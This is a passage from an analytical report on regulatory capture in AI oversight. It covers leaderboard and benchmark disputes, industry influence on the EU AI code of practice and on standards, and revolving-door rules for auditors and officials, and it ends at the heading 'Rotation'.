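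The first dispute was about Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google in the first three months of that year. They found none from academic laboratories.

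Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. A version's measured score is its true skill plus some chance error, because only a limited number of people vote on it. If a company tests N versions from the same family and their measured scores are β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, then on average

max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ) > β̂ₖ

for any single version k, as long as the scores vary and N is at least 2. For example, if the chance error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

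Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so it was probably luck, but a company allowed to hide the lower score could have published only the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These experiments are a better guide than the paper's simulation, because the text gives conflicting results for it, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

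Companies can also collect the questions that users put to their models on the site, and they get more questions by testing more versions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They also trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the site. The extra data did little for other tasks, so, as with KPMG's bank files, the result improved much more than the work it was supposed to represent.

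Most of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had already asked the organisers why users saw its model so rarely. Their experiments on identical copies and training data are still convincing, because the results don't depend on anyone's motives. Choosing among several versions is normal product development, and the version that users prefer may be better for them, but the score becomes misleading when the company hides the other versions.

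The second dispute was about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models managed about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On the same day, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

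Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark. Many people who worked on the problems didn't know about that role, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open with them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it denied using them to guide o3's development.

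Access to a test doesn't prove that a company benefited from it. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored lower than OpenAI had claimed, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports several explanations that don't involve cheating. Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems, and the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December and ran with less computing power.

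A better check is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. But in the hardest tier, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight of the hardest-tier problems at least once, and that five of those were among the 20 OpenAI hadn't seen.

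These results suggest that access gave the later models no large advantage, but the comparison could have missed a moderate one. With only 53 withheld solutions in the easier tiers, it has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the advantage is about 21 percentage points or more. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 problems, so the comparison can't show whether seeing the questions helped. The results also don't settle what happened with o3.

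### From government to AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, had found 98 senior officials from the Biden administration in the AI industry by 3 August 2026 (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

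The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, and its methods suit that purpose. It searched for officials who had joined the industry, which it defines broadly to include chip makers, lobby groups, consultancies and venture capital firms. It doesn't say how many similar officials went elsewhere, so the list can't show whether AI companies attract an unusual share of them. The list also covers only one administration.

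Most of the people the group describes used to work on national security, foreign policy or chip manufacturing, and now work on policy or government business. They may know how officials make decisions and whom to call, but that knowledge is probably more useful for lobbying or winning contracts than for passing a safety test.

Elizabeth Kelly's move is closer to auditing. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and led it when it signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She has since joined Anthropic, as The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* reports. Someone in her position would know a lot about how the institute first approached testing, though that knowledge loses value as the institute's methods change. The Daily Beast doesn't suggest she shared anything confidential.

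Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers, who had each overseen a federal agency's own use of AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This counts against the idea that a government AI post is mainly a route into a new career in industry. But someone who came from a technology company and went back to one would also have continued an existing career. Chief AI officers also don't inspect AI developers, so their careers are weak evidence of what testers will do.

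Neither these accounts of former officials nor the published accounts of Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath show a former official giving an AI company confidential audit plans. There may have been few plans worth leaking so far, since government testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary and the companies help to arrange it. A leak could also go unnoticed. The KPMG scheme lasted almost two years and was discovered only because Sweet's warning made one partner suspicious. A former AI tester could help her new employer without leaving a trace, just by remembering which dangerous requests her team always tried and which it never did.

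## How companies shape the rules before they bind

Before a rule binds, companies can influence which problems officials study, what evidence they read and what the final text demands. A company that helped write a test already knows what it contains, without anyone leaking it. If the final rule is weak, even an honest and skilled inspector can only apply it as written, and restrictions on her career won't make it stronger.

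Companies' advice can also improve a rule, since someone who has never tested a frontier model may demand an impossible test or overlook a necessary one. Influence amounts to capture only if the outcome is against the public interest, and most research on AI has documented industry's influence without measuring whether it was.

### Setting the agenda

In their interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues also showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. Of the 15 mechanisms in their results, agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Only one expert thought companies might be swamping officials with material.

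These figures are counts of expert opinions, and the table may have prompted some of those opinions. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so nobody described the process from inside. Most did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though the US had little such policy in early 2024.

The experts gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies tell officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or that officials must choose between safety and innovation. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images leaves police and military uses of AI unexamined. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

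Companies can also set the agenda by supplying most of the speakers at hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But people from an industry don't always speak for it, and the last hearing, on insiders' perspectives, included former employees of AI companies who wanted stricter oversight.

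It is hard to prove that a company set an official's agenda, because a senator may worry about China without a company's prompting. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before drafting begins may matter most, since it largely determines what the law will look like. That period also tends to produce the fewest public documents.

### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for corporate influence in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and noted which mechanisms appeared.

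Of these articles, 25 came from a collection the team had built through its own reading. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. Most instances involved attempts to shape public debate or ways of getting around the law. In 49 articles, they also found an argument that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

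The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

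Even perfect labels could not show that influence changed a rule. Journalists report influence when somebody notices it, so a public campaign that fails may get more coverage than a private call that works. Birhane and colleagues did not compare rules that companies lobbied on with similar rules that companies left alone, and they acknowledge that their results do not measure causal effects. Some of their mechanisms, such as breaking copyright law, may not change any rule.

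The paper concludes that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but a count of 249 instances can't establish that it is one. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

### Supplying evidence

US federal agencies usually invite public comments before making a rule. If companies were trying to overwhelm officials with technical material, some of it should appear in those comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

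Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. The study's estimates imply that a comment of typical length from a business has about four citations, compared with seven from a trade association, nine from a civil society group and nearly ten from a university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and others cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier research had found among food companies. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

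This is fairly good evidence against the idea that businesses use public comments to overwhelm officials with references. It is much weaker evidence against information capture in general, because a developer that withholds its test results would also cite very little. The business group also included every kind of company that commented, and frontier developers may behave differently from other companies.

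The study also did not measure whether the comments changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on the final text of other federal rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a comment mainly to protect its rule in court.

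Companies can also pay others to produce evidence. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the technology trade group CCIA Europe commissioned a report to inform its comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check such a report, but it doesn't make the report wrong. Checking is harder when the evidence is a developer's own test results. If officials can rerun the tests and get the same answer, the company has contributed expertise, but they can't tell whether it has when the company asks them to rely on results that nobody else may examine.

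### Drafting text: the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models but leaves many details open. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to timing, since lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives more weight to lobbying. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, found that technology companies had disproportionate access to officials in 2023 and largely succeeded in keeping strict requirements for these models out of the Act.

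A code of practice was meant to supply the missing details. It is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate tool. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply. In practice, whoever shaped the code helped decide what counts as complying with the law.

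Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, which began in September 2024 and drew on about 1,000 participants. At each stage, the European Commission invited providers of general-purpose models, as the code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were from the US. Other participants could not attend and, according to the report's sources, never received the minutes. At the ordinary meetings, they submitted questions online and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft.

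Companies complained too. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. An article published by IAPP argued that the drafting team was too academic and that providers should have had a larger role because they understand the technology. Google was right about the numbers, but attending a meeting of hundreds, where most people cannot speak, gives a company much less influence than a small workshop with the people writing the text.

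The campaigners' best evidence is a single change. The second draft listed large-scale, illegal discrimination among the risks that developers must assess. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical words, to make assessing this risk optional, and in the third draft it was. The third draft also softened several copyright duties. For example, companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about datasets obtained from others, instead of carrying out "due diligence" on them.

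The companies also had leverage, because the Commission wanted them to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. After the third draft, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, drafting paused while providers were consulted. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. They also pointed out that the Commission, where Nemitz was once an official, could have adopted the code, or a stricter one, without any signatures.

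However, other pressures pushed in the same direction. The Commission had promised to cut regulation, and the US government had sent it a letter opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also justified treating risks to fundamental rights differently by saying that a developer often can't know how others will use its model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. That argument may be wrong, but it is serious, and someone with no ties to Google could have made it.

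The final code, which the Commission received in July 2025, was a compromise. Developers must consider a broader range of possible risks, but the list of risks every developer must assess still leaves out fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told IAPP that members had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, and that providers had "obtained important concessions".

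The campaigners do not report how many of the companies' requests the drafters refused. If companies asked for 50 changes and got ten, a report covering only those ten would look much like one on a process that granted every request. A complete list of requests, with the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, would be far better evidence. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called for a public report on how the code was made, including how officials should handle lobbying.

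Such a list would also help separate companies' expertise from their preferences. If a company shows that a proposed test gives random results, the drafters need to know that, and other laboratories can check it. But whether developers should have to look for illegal discrimination is mostly a question about what the law should protect. A company's engineers have no special authority on that question, although they may know how difficult the assessment would be.

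Another test is whether the code demands less than the law. The AI Act requires providers to keep information about the energy they use in developing a model, but the code allegedly allows exceptions. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. A confirmed gap would show that the code had weakened a legal duty, but showing that a company was responsible would still require records of the drafting.

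Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but insiders said they also summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone in that position could favour a client by leaving out an awkward objection, though nobody has shown that this happened. Euronews reported that two campaign groups complained to the Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that it would be important to know whether the firms had declared them.

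### Sitting on standards committees

Technical standards give companies a less visible way to shape the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, is writing standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The work of this unelected committee therefore has legal force. Its standards matter less for frontier models than the code of practice does, because they mainly concern particular uses of AI.

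National standards bodies choose the delegates, whose employers usually pay for their time. Large companies can afford to send someone to years of meetings, but a charity with two policy staff generally can't. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count in *Bias baked in* (2025), just over half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies, and about a tenth from civil society.

Those shares measure participation but not influence over the outcome. The committee works largely by consensus, so a determined minority can block a proposal, and companies often disagree. For example, a medical device maker that already meets strict standards may want AI suppliers to meet them too. Consultants are also hard to classify without knowing who their clients are.

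Delaying rules can benefit companies as much as weakening their wording. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down standards bodies. The AI Act standards were late, and partly for that reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compared the package containing that proposal with technology companies' positions. But a match between a proposal and what an industry wants is weak evidence of capture, as it was for Stigler's truck limits. Volunteers writing standards for a new technology might well have been late without any obstruction.

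Independent laboratories can test a finished standard without knowing anyone's motives. They could apply it to sound systems and to systems with known faults, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. If many faulty systems pass, the committee's records could show who opposed a stricter version and why. If the faulty systems fail and the sound ones pass, the industry's majority on the committee probably did little harm.

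### Voluntary promises that become the yardstick

A company can also write its own rules, which lawmakers may later adopt. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in 2023, and leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

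Since then, safety frameworks have become part of the law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The EU code also calls for developers of the most capable models to write one. Lawmakers had little else to copy, since companies had done most of the practical work on testing for severe risks.

An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can only be as strict as the framework. Suppose a developer has promised to test for biological weapons risks every three months. If it changes the promise to once a year, it can do a quarter of the testing and the auditor will still find full compliance. A careful developer that promises a lot and misses one deadline will also look worse than a careless one that promises little.

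Comparing frameworks from before and after such a law takes effect would help show whether companies are exploiting this. If developers replaced firm commitments with vague ones once they could be penalised for breaking them, and gave no technical reason, that would suggest they were lowering the standard to protect themselves. Commitments can also change because a test has stopped being useful, so each change would need to be examined separately.

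### Do strict rules protect the leading companies?

Unlike the critics above, who assume that companies want weaker rules, others accuse leading AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to obtain strict rules that their competitors can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was largely responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

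The economic argument, though limited, is sound because many compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $25 million would spend 20%. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety rules are vulnerable to this kind of exploitation even though the public supports them.

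Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported SB 53, whose main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold answers much of the complaint about start-ups, because a start-up with $25 million in revenue would not have to publish a safety framework. But the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers. A company that already does what a law requires can comply at almost no extra cost, while a rival that doesn't has to catch up. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them.

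Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One thought that AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. The other pointed out that regulation adds little to the barriers facing a new developer when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. That objection has held up better, though it applies less to companies that adapt existing models or give them away.

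People who accuse others of capture may have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from companies that would benefit from less regulation. Sacks kept hundreds of AI-related investments while in government. His argument could still be correct, and so could Anthropic's warnings about AI, even if regulation suited the company.

The two accusations are also compatible. A leading developer might prefer a rule strict enough to burden its rivals but close enough to its own practice to cost it little. Comparing what the rule requires with what each company already does would test this. A company's support for a rule that would be expensive for it is better evidence of sincerity than support for one it already meets. Neither kind of support shows whether the rule is good for the public, which depends on how much harm the rule prevents and how much of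 a burden it places on everyone.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leaked bill is unusually direct evidence of what one developer wanted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require the people who evaluate AI models to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws.

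Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage. The reply addressed only the drafting of that provision and left the other objections largely unanswered.

The licences for evaluators in the Great American AI Act would let the government reject an evaluator that lacked skill or independence. Without licences, a developer that chooses its own evaluator could look for an undemanding one. But licences can also keep out new evaluators, much as airline regulation kept out new airlines, and the first licences may well go to evaluators that already work for the big developers. The effect of this provision would therefore depend on who chooses the evaluator and what other checks the law imposes.

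The court test favours developers more clearly. Officials would have to prove that a catastrophe was both possible and imminent, often with evidence held by the company they wanted to stop. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be dangerous for years before anyone could call the danger imminent. But a strict test would also protect a company from an administration that wanted to punish it for political reasons. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the government had blocked two of its models earlier in the year.

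The provision on state laws could serve the public or the company. A single national standard saves every developer the cost of following different state laws, and it may protect people in states that have no such laws. But if the national standard is weaker than the state laws it replaces, people in those states lose protection. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Replacing state laws with a federal standard is a different proposal, so the leaked bill doesn't prove that he changed his mind.

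Critics found the bill too lenient, so it fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic wants the strictest possible rules to burden its competitors. It fits better with the idea that Anthropic wants a moderate national rule close to what it already does, but a company that sincerely believed Congress would pass nothing stricter could easily take the same position.

Interest groups of every kind write bills for Congress, and circulating a draft isn't capture. If Congress passed the draft's terms, evidence on whether that was capture would include earlier versions of the bill, the company's private advice to congressional staff, and its response to proposals for stricter terms. If Anthropic could show, with figures others could check, that a licensing scheme would leave too few qualified evaluators, it would be contributing expertise. If it praised strong oversight in public but privately asked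 staff to remove it, the case for attempted capture would be much stronger. Some of Wei and colleagues' sources had already described companies that supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private.

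## Restrictions on who may oversee or audit, and their cost in expertise

Most revolving-door rules restrict individuals. An overseer can require its staff to disclose their ties or sell stock, keep them off certain cases, impose a cooling-off period before they join or after they leave, or rotate which companies they oversee. Each restriction addresses only part of what a recruit brings from her former company. For example, selling her shares doesn't end her friendships there, and waiting a year may not correct a blind spot.

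Accounting has some of the most detailed rules, because investors have little use for an auditor they suspect of siding with the company. After scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) implemented it with detailed rules on personnel. According to the Center for Audit Quality, an SEC official has since said that the agency may revisit its independence rules, but not before 2027.

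### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure lets other people judge whether a conflict of interest might have affected a finding, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Other restrictions depend on disclosure, since a manager who doesn't know about an inspector's ties to a company can't keep her off its case.

Overseers often don't know where their staff go next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had no process for collecting this information. The FDIC therefore could not easily tell when to recheck a departing examiner's work. It later announced a three-year pilot that requires departing examiners to report their next job, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. The Federal Reserve had policies on the revolving door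 but also did not "systematically collect employment data" needed to apply them, in GAO's words as quoted by regreport.info (2017). An AI testing institute with a few dozen staff could keep such records at almost no cost.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes public registers of AI auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a practical interest in how strict the rules are. An auditor could reveal very little by writing a vague entry such as "past work for several AI companies". A useful entry would give the company, the job, the dates and the value of any stock.

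Recusal usually depends on people reporting their own ties, so it does little about someone who only hopes for a job. The SEC (2021) expects the largest accounting firms to make staff promptly report job negotiations with a client, to take them off that client's audit immediately, and to review the audit work they have already done. The review is valuable because an auditor may have become lenient long before the negotiations began.

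A US bill would have extended recusal for people arriving from industry. Compliance Week's *Legislation seeks curbs on regulatory revolving door* reports that it would have barred senior financial regulators from official actions that directly or substantially benefited anyone who had employed them in the two years before they joined. In AI oversight, a rule like this might also keep a recruit from writing general testing methods, unlike the existing one-year impartiality rule. It would be hard to apply to such methods, though, because nobody may know which developer a new method favours until several developers have been tested with it.

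At a small oversight body, recusal can also leave nobody to do the work. If an institute has only two people who can test for biological weapons risks and both came from the same developer, it can't test that developer's models properly without breaking its recusal rule.

### Selling stock

A recruit who sells all her stock in a company no longer gains when its share price rises. Accounting rules bar a firm from auditing a company if the firm, anyone involved in the audit or a member of their immediate family owns even one share directly. Someone who inherits shares must sell them within 30 days of both learning about them and being able to sell them. The rules allow small holdings through diversified funds.

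AI auditors would find these rules harder to follow. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own stock in the developers, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. They recommend that a lead auditor not directly own stock in the company she audits, but that others on the team be allowed to keep theirs if they disclose it.

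The second part of that recommendation leaves a conflict of interest. If a team member owns $2 million of a developer's stock and a bad finding would lower the stock's value by 5%, the finding would cost her $100,000. Disclosing the stock would let readers know about that potential loss, but she would still bear it.

An auditor who owns shares in one developer might profit from delaying a rival's model, so a rule for AI auditors should probably cover stock in any frontier developer. But a recruit who has sold all her stock may still have a right to return to her old job.

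### Cooling-off before joining

A waiting period before joining is meant to weaken a recruit's ties to her former employer and to stop her from judging her own work. Under the SEC's rules, a former employee of a client may join the client's accounting firm immediately, but she can't take part in or influence any audit that covers a period when she worked for the client. Applied to AI, this rule would keep a researcher who left a developer in June 2026 out of an audit of the developer's conduct that year. She could take part in the audit of 2027, even if the developer were still using a safety test she had designed.

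The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) address this problem more directly. They tell internal auditors not to assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The standards presume that an auditor can't be objective about an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months. After that, her objectivity is a matter of judgement. The main worry is self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective on one's own work.

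Suppose a developer staffs an internal audit team with two former product managers, who set launch dates, and two former researchers, who designed its test for biological weapons risks. For the first year, the developer could follow the standard by having each pair check the other's old unit. The former researchers would check whether launches waited for safety approval, and the former product managers would check whether the biological weapons test was adequate.

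The arrangement has two weaknesses. The former product managers may not understand the test well enough to criticise it, so they might have to rely on the colleagues who designed it. Some activities also involve more than one unit. If the product team adjusted a model after the research team had tested it, all four auditors may share responsibility for what went wrong. The developer would then need someone else to do the audit, perhaps from its security department or from outside.

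Waiting 12 months does little to remove the researchers' conflict of interest, because they still designed the test. A better rule for them would last until someone else had substantially rewritten it. The wait also does little to make an auditor independent if she hopes to return to the product unit, since she may work for her old manager again.

Moving auditors around also doesn't address the interests they share, since all four work for the developer and probably own its stock. The standards list investments among possible conflicts of interest and warn against basing an auditor's pay mainly on the opinions of the managers she audits. They also require someone outside the audit department to oversee any audit of a function that the head of internal audit runs. These measures can make internal audit more useful to a board, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider it independent enough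 on its own to reassure outsiders.

### Cooling-off after leaving

The best-known personnel rule under Sarbanes-Oxley applies to auditors who go to work for a client. When an auditor does this, the risks are that she was lenient beforehand, that she knows how her old team works, and that her former colleagues will trust her too readily.

The rule bans an accounting firm from auditing a public company if a recent member of the firm's audit team has taken a senior financial role there, such as chief executive, finance chief or head of internal audit. A member counts as recent if she worked on the company's audit in the year before the firm began auditing the accounts for the year she was hired. The wait can therefore be much longer than 12 months. If a company files its annual report on 1 March each year and an auditor last works on its accounts on 31 March 2025, she can't take such a job at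 any time in 2026 without disqualifying her firm.

The penalty makes this rule fairly easy to enforce, and nobody has to prove that the auditor did the company a favour. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* confirms that the accounting firm is no longer independent if someone breaks the rule. The company may then have to find another auditor, so both sides have a strong reason to check the dates.

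The rule is also easy to avoid. It doesn't cover jobs with no influence over the accounts, so a company could hire the auditor as an adviser and learn about her old team's methods. It also makes exceptions for junior team members who spent ten hours or less on the audit, for people who arrive through a merger, and for emergencies.

A similar rule for AI would have to cover more jobs, since a tester hired into an ordinary research post could still help a developer prepare for an audit. It could also tempt a developer to disqualify an entire audit firm it considered too strict by hiring one of the firm's testers. An exception for firms that report the hire and replace the audit team would reduce this risk.

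Post-employment rules for US officials vary in strength. Under *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, senior bank examiners may not accept pay from certain banks for a year after leaving. The law is looser for most officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* says it focuses on former officials' attempts to influence their old colleagues. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* adds that former officials may not represent private clients in matters they handled in government.

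For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their former agency to try to influence it. But they can immediately join a regulated company and advise it behind the scenes. A former head of CAISI could therefore help a developer prepare for CAISI's tests, as long as she did not disclose confidential information and left communication with CAISI to others.

### Do the restrictions change behaviour?

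Studies of former auditors show why lawmakers wanted a cooling-off period. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied companies that employed a former partner of their current accounting firm as an officer or director in 1998 and 1999. Accruals record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands, which leaves room for judgement. Menon and Williams used a standard model to estimate each company's normal accruals and treated the rest as abnormal.

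Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals than others, even those that had performed similarly. They were also more likely than expected to just meet analysts' profit forecasts and less likely to just miss them, which is consistent with adjusting their accounts to reach a target.

These results can't show whether the former partners caused the difference, because companies that already stretched the rules may have preferred to hire them. They also don't separate the effect of old colleagues' trust from the effect of a former partner's knowledge of how to get past an audit. Changing the audit team might address only the first, since a new team would be less likely to trust her but might still use the methods she knew.

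Geiger (2002), an accounting professor who wrote to the SEC about its proposed rule, reported a similar pattern among companies that hired finance chiefs and controllers from their current audit firm. He supported the restriction but said he couldn't test whether it would work. Later studies he co-wrote found no link between the quality of a company's accruals and hiring its finance chief from its own auditor. So the evidence justifies some caution about these moves but doesn't establish that a one-year wait prevents bad accounts.

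There is better evidence that officials care about cooling-off rules. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusually many people just below that salary at 35 agencies. On average, about 31% of staff at these agencies gave up around $11,000 in pay to stay under it, mainly by passing up promotions and taking smaller raises.

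The ban did not apply to the SEC's staff until 2013, and clustering below the salary threshold appeared there only afterwards, so it is unlikely to come from some quirk of government pay scales. Any ban that depends on salary has a weakness, because the officials most interested in an industry job can arrange to avoid it. An AI overseer would do better to base a ban on what a person inspected.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with this clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies. That fits the idea that officials were trying to please future employers, but these agencies differ in other ways, such as having more freedom from the White House. Fewer regulations may also be better for the public, but the researchers take no position on that.

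Evidence is mixed on whether bans keep people out of industry or lobbying. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research that found limited effects on public utility commissioners and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. Tenekedjieva's insurance study suggests that stricter rules can change what officials do before they leave, although exams by other commissioners fell, for unexplained reasons, when the rules changed.

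### Rotation

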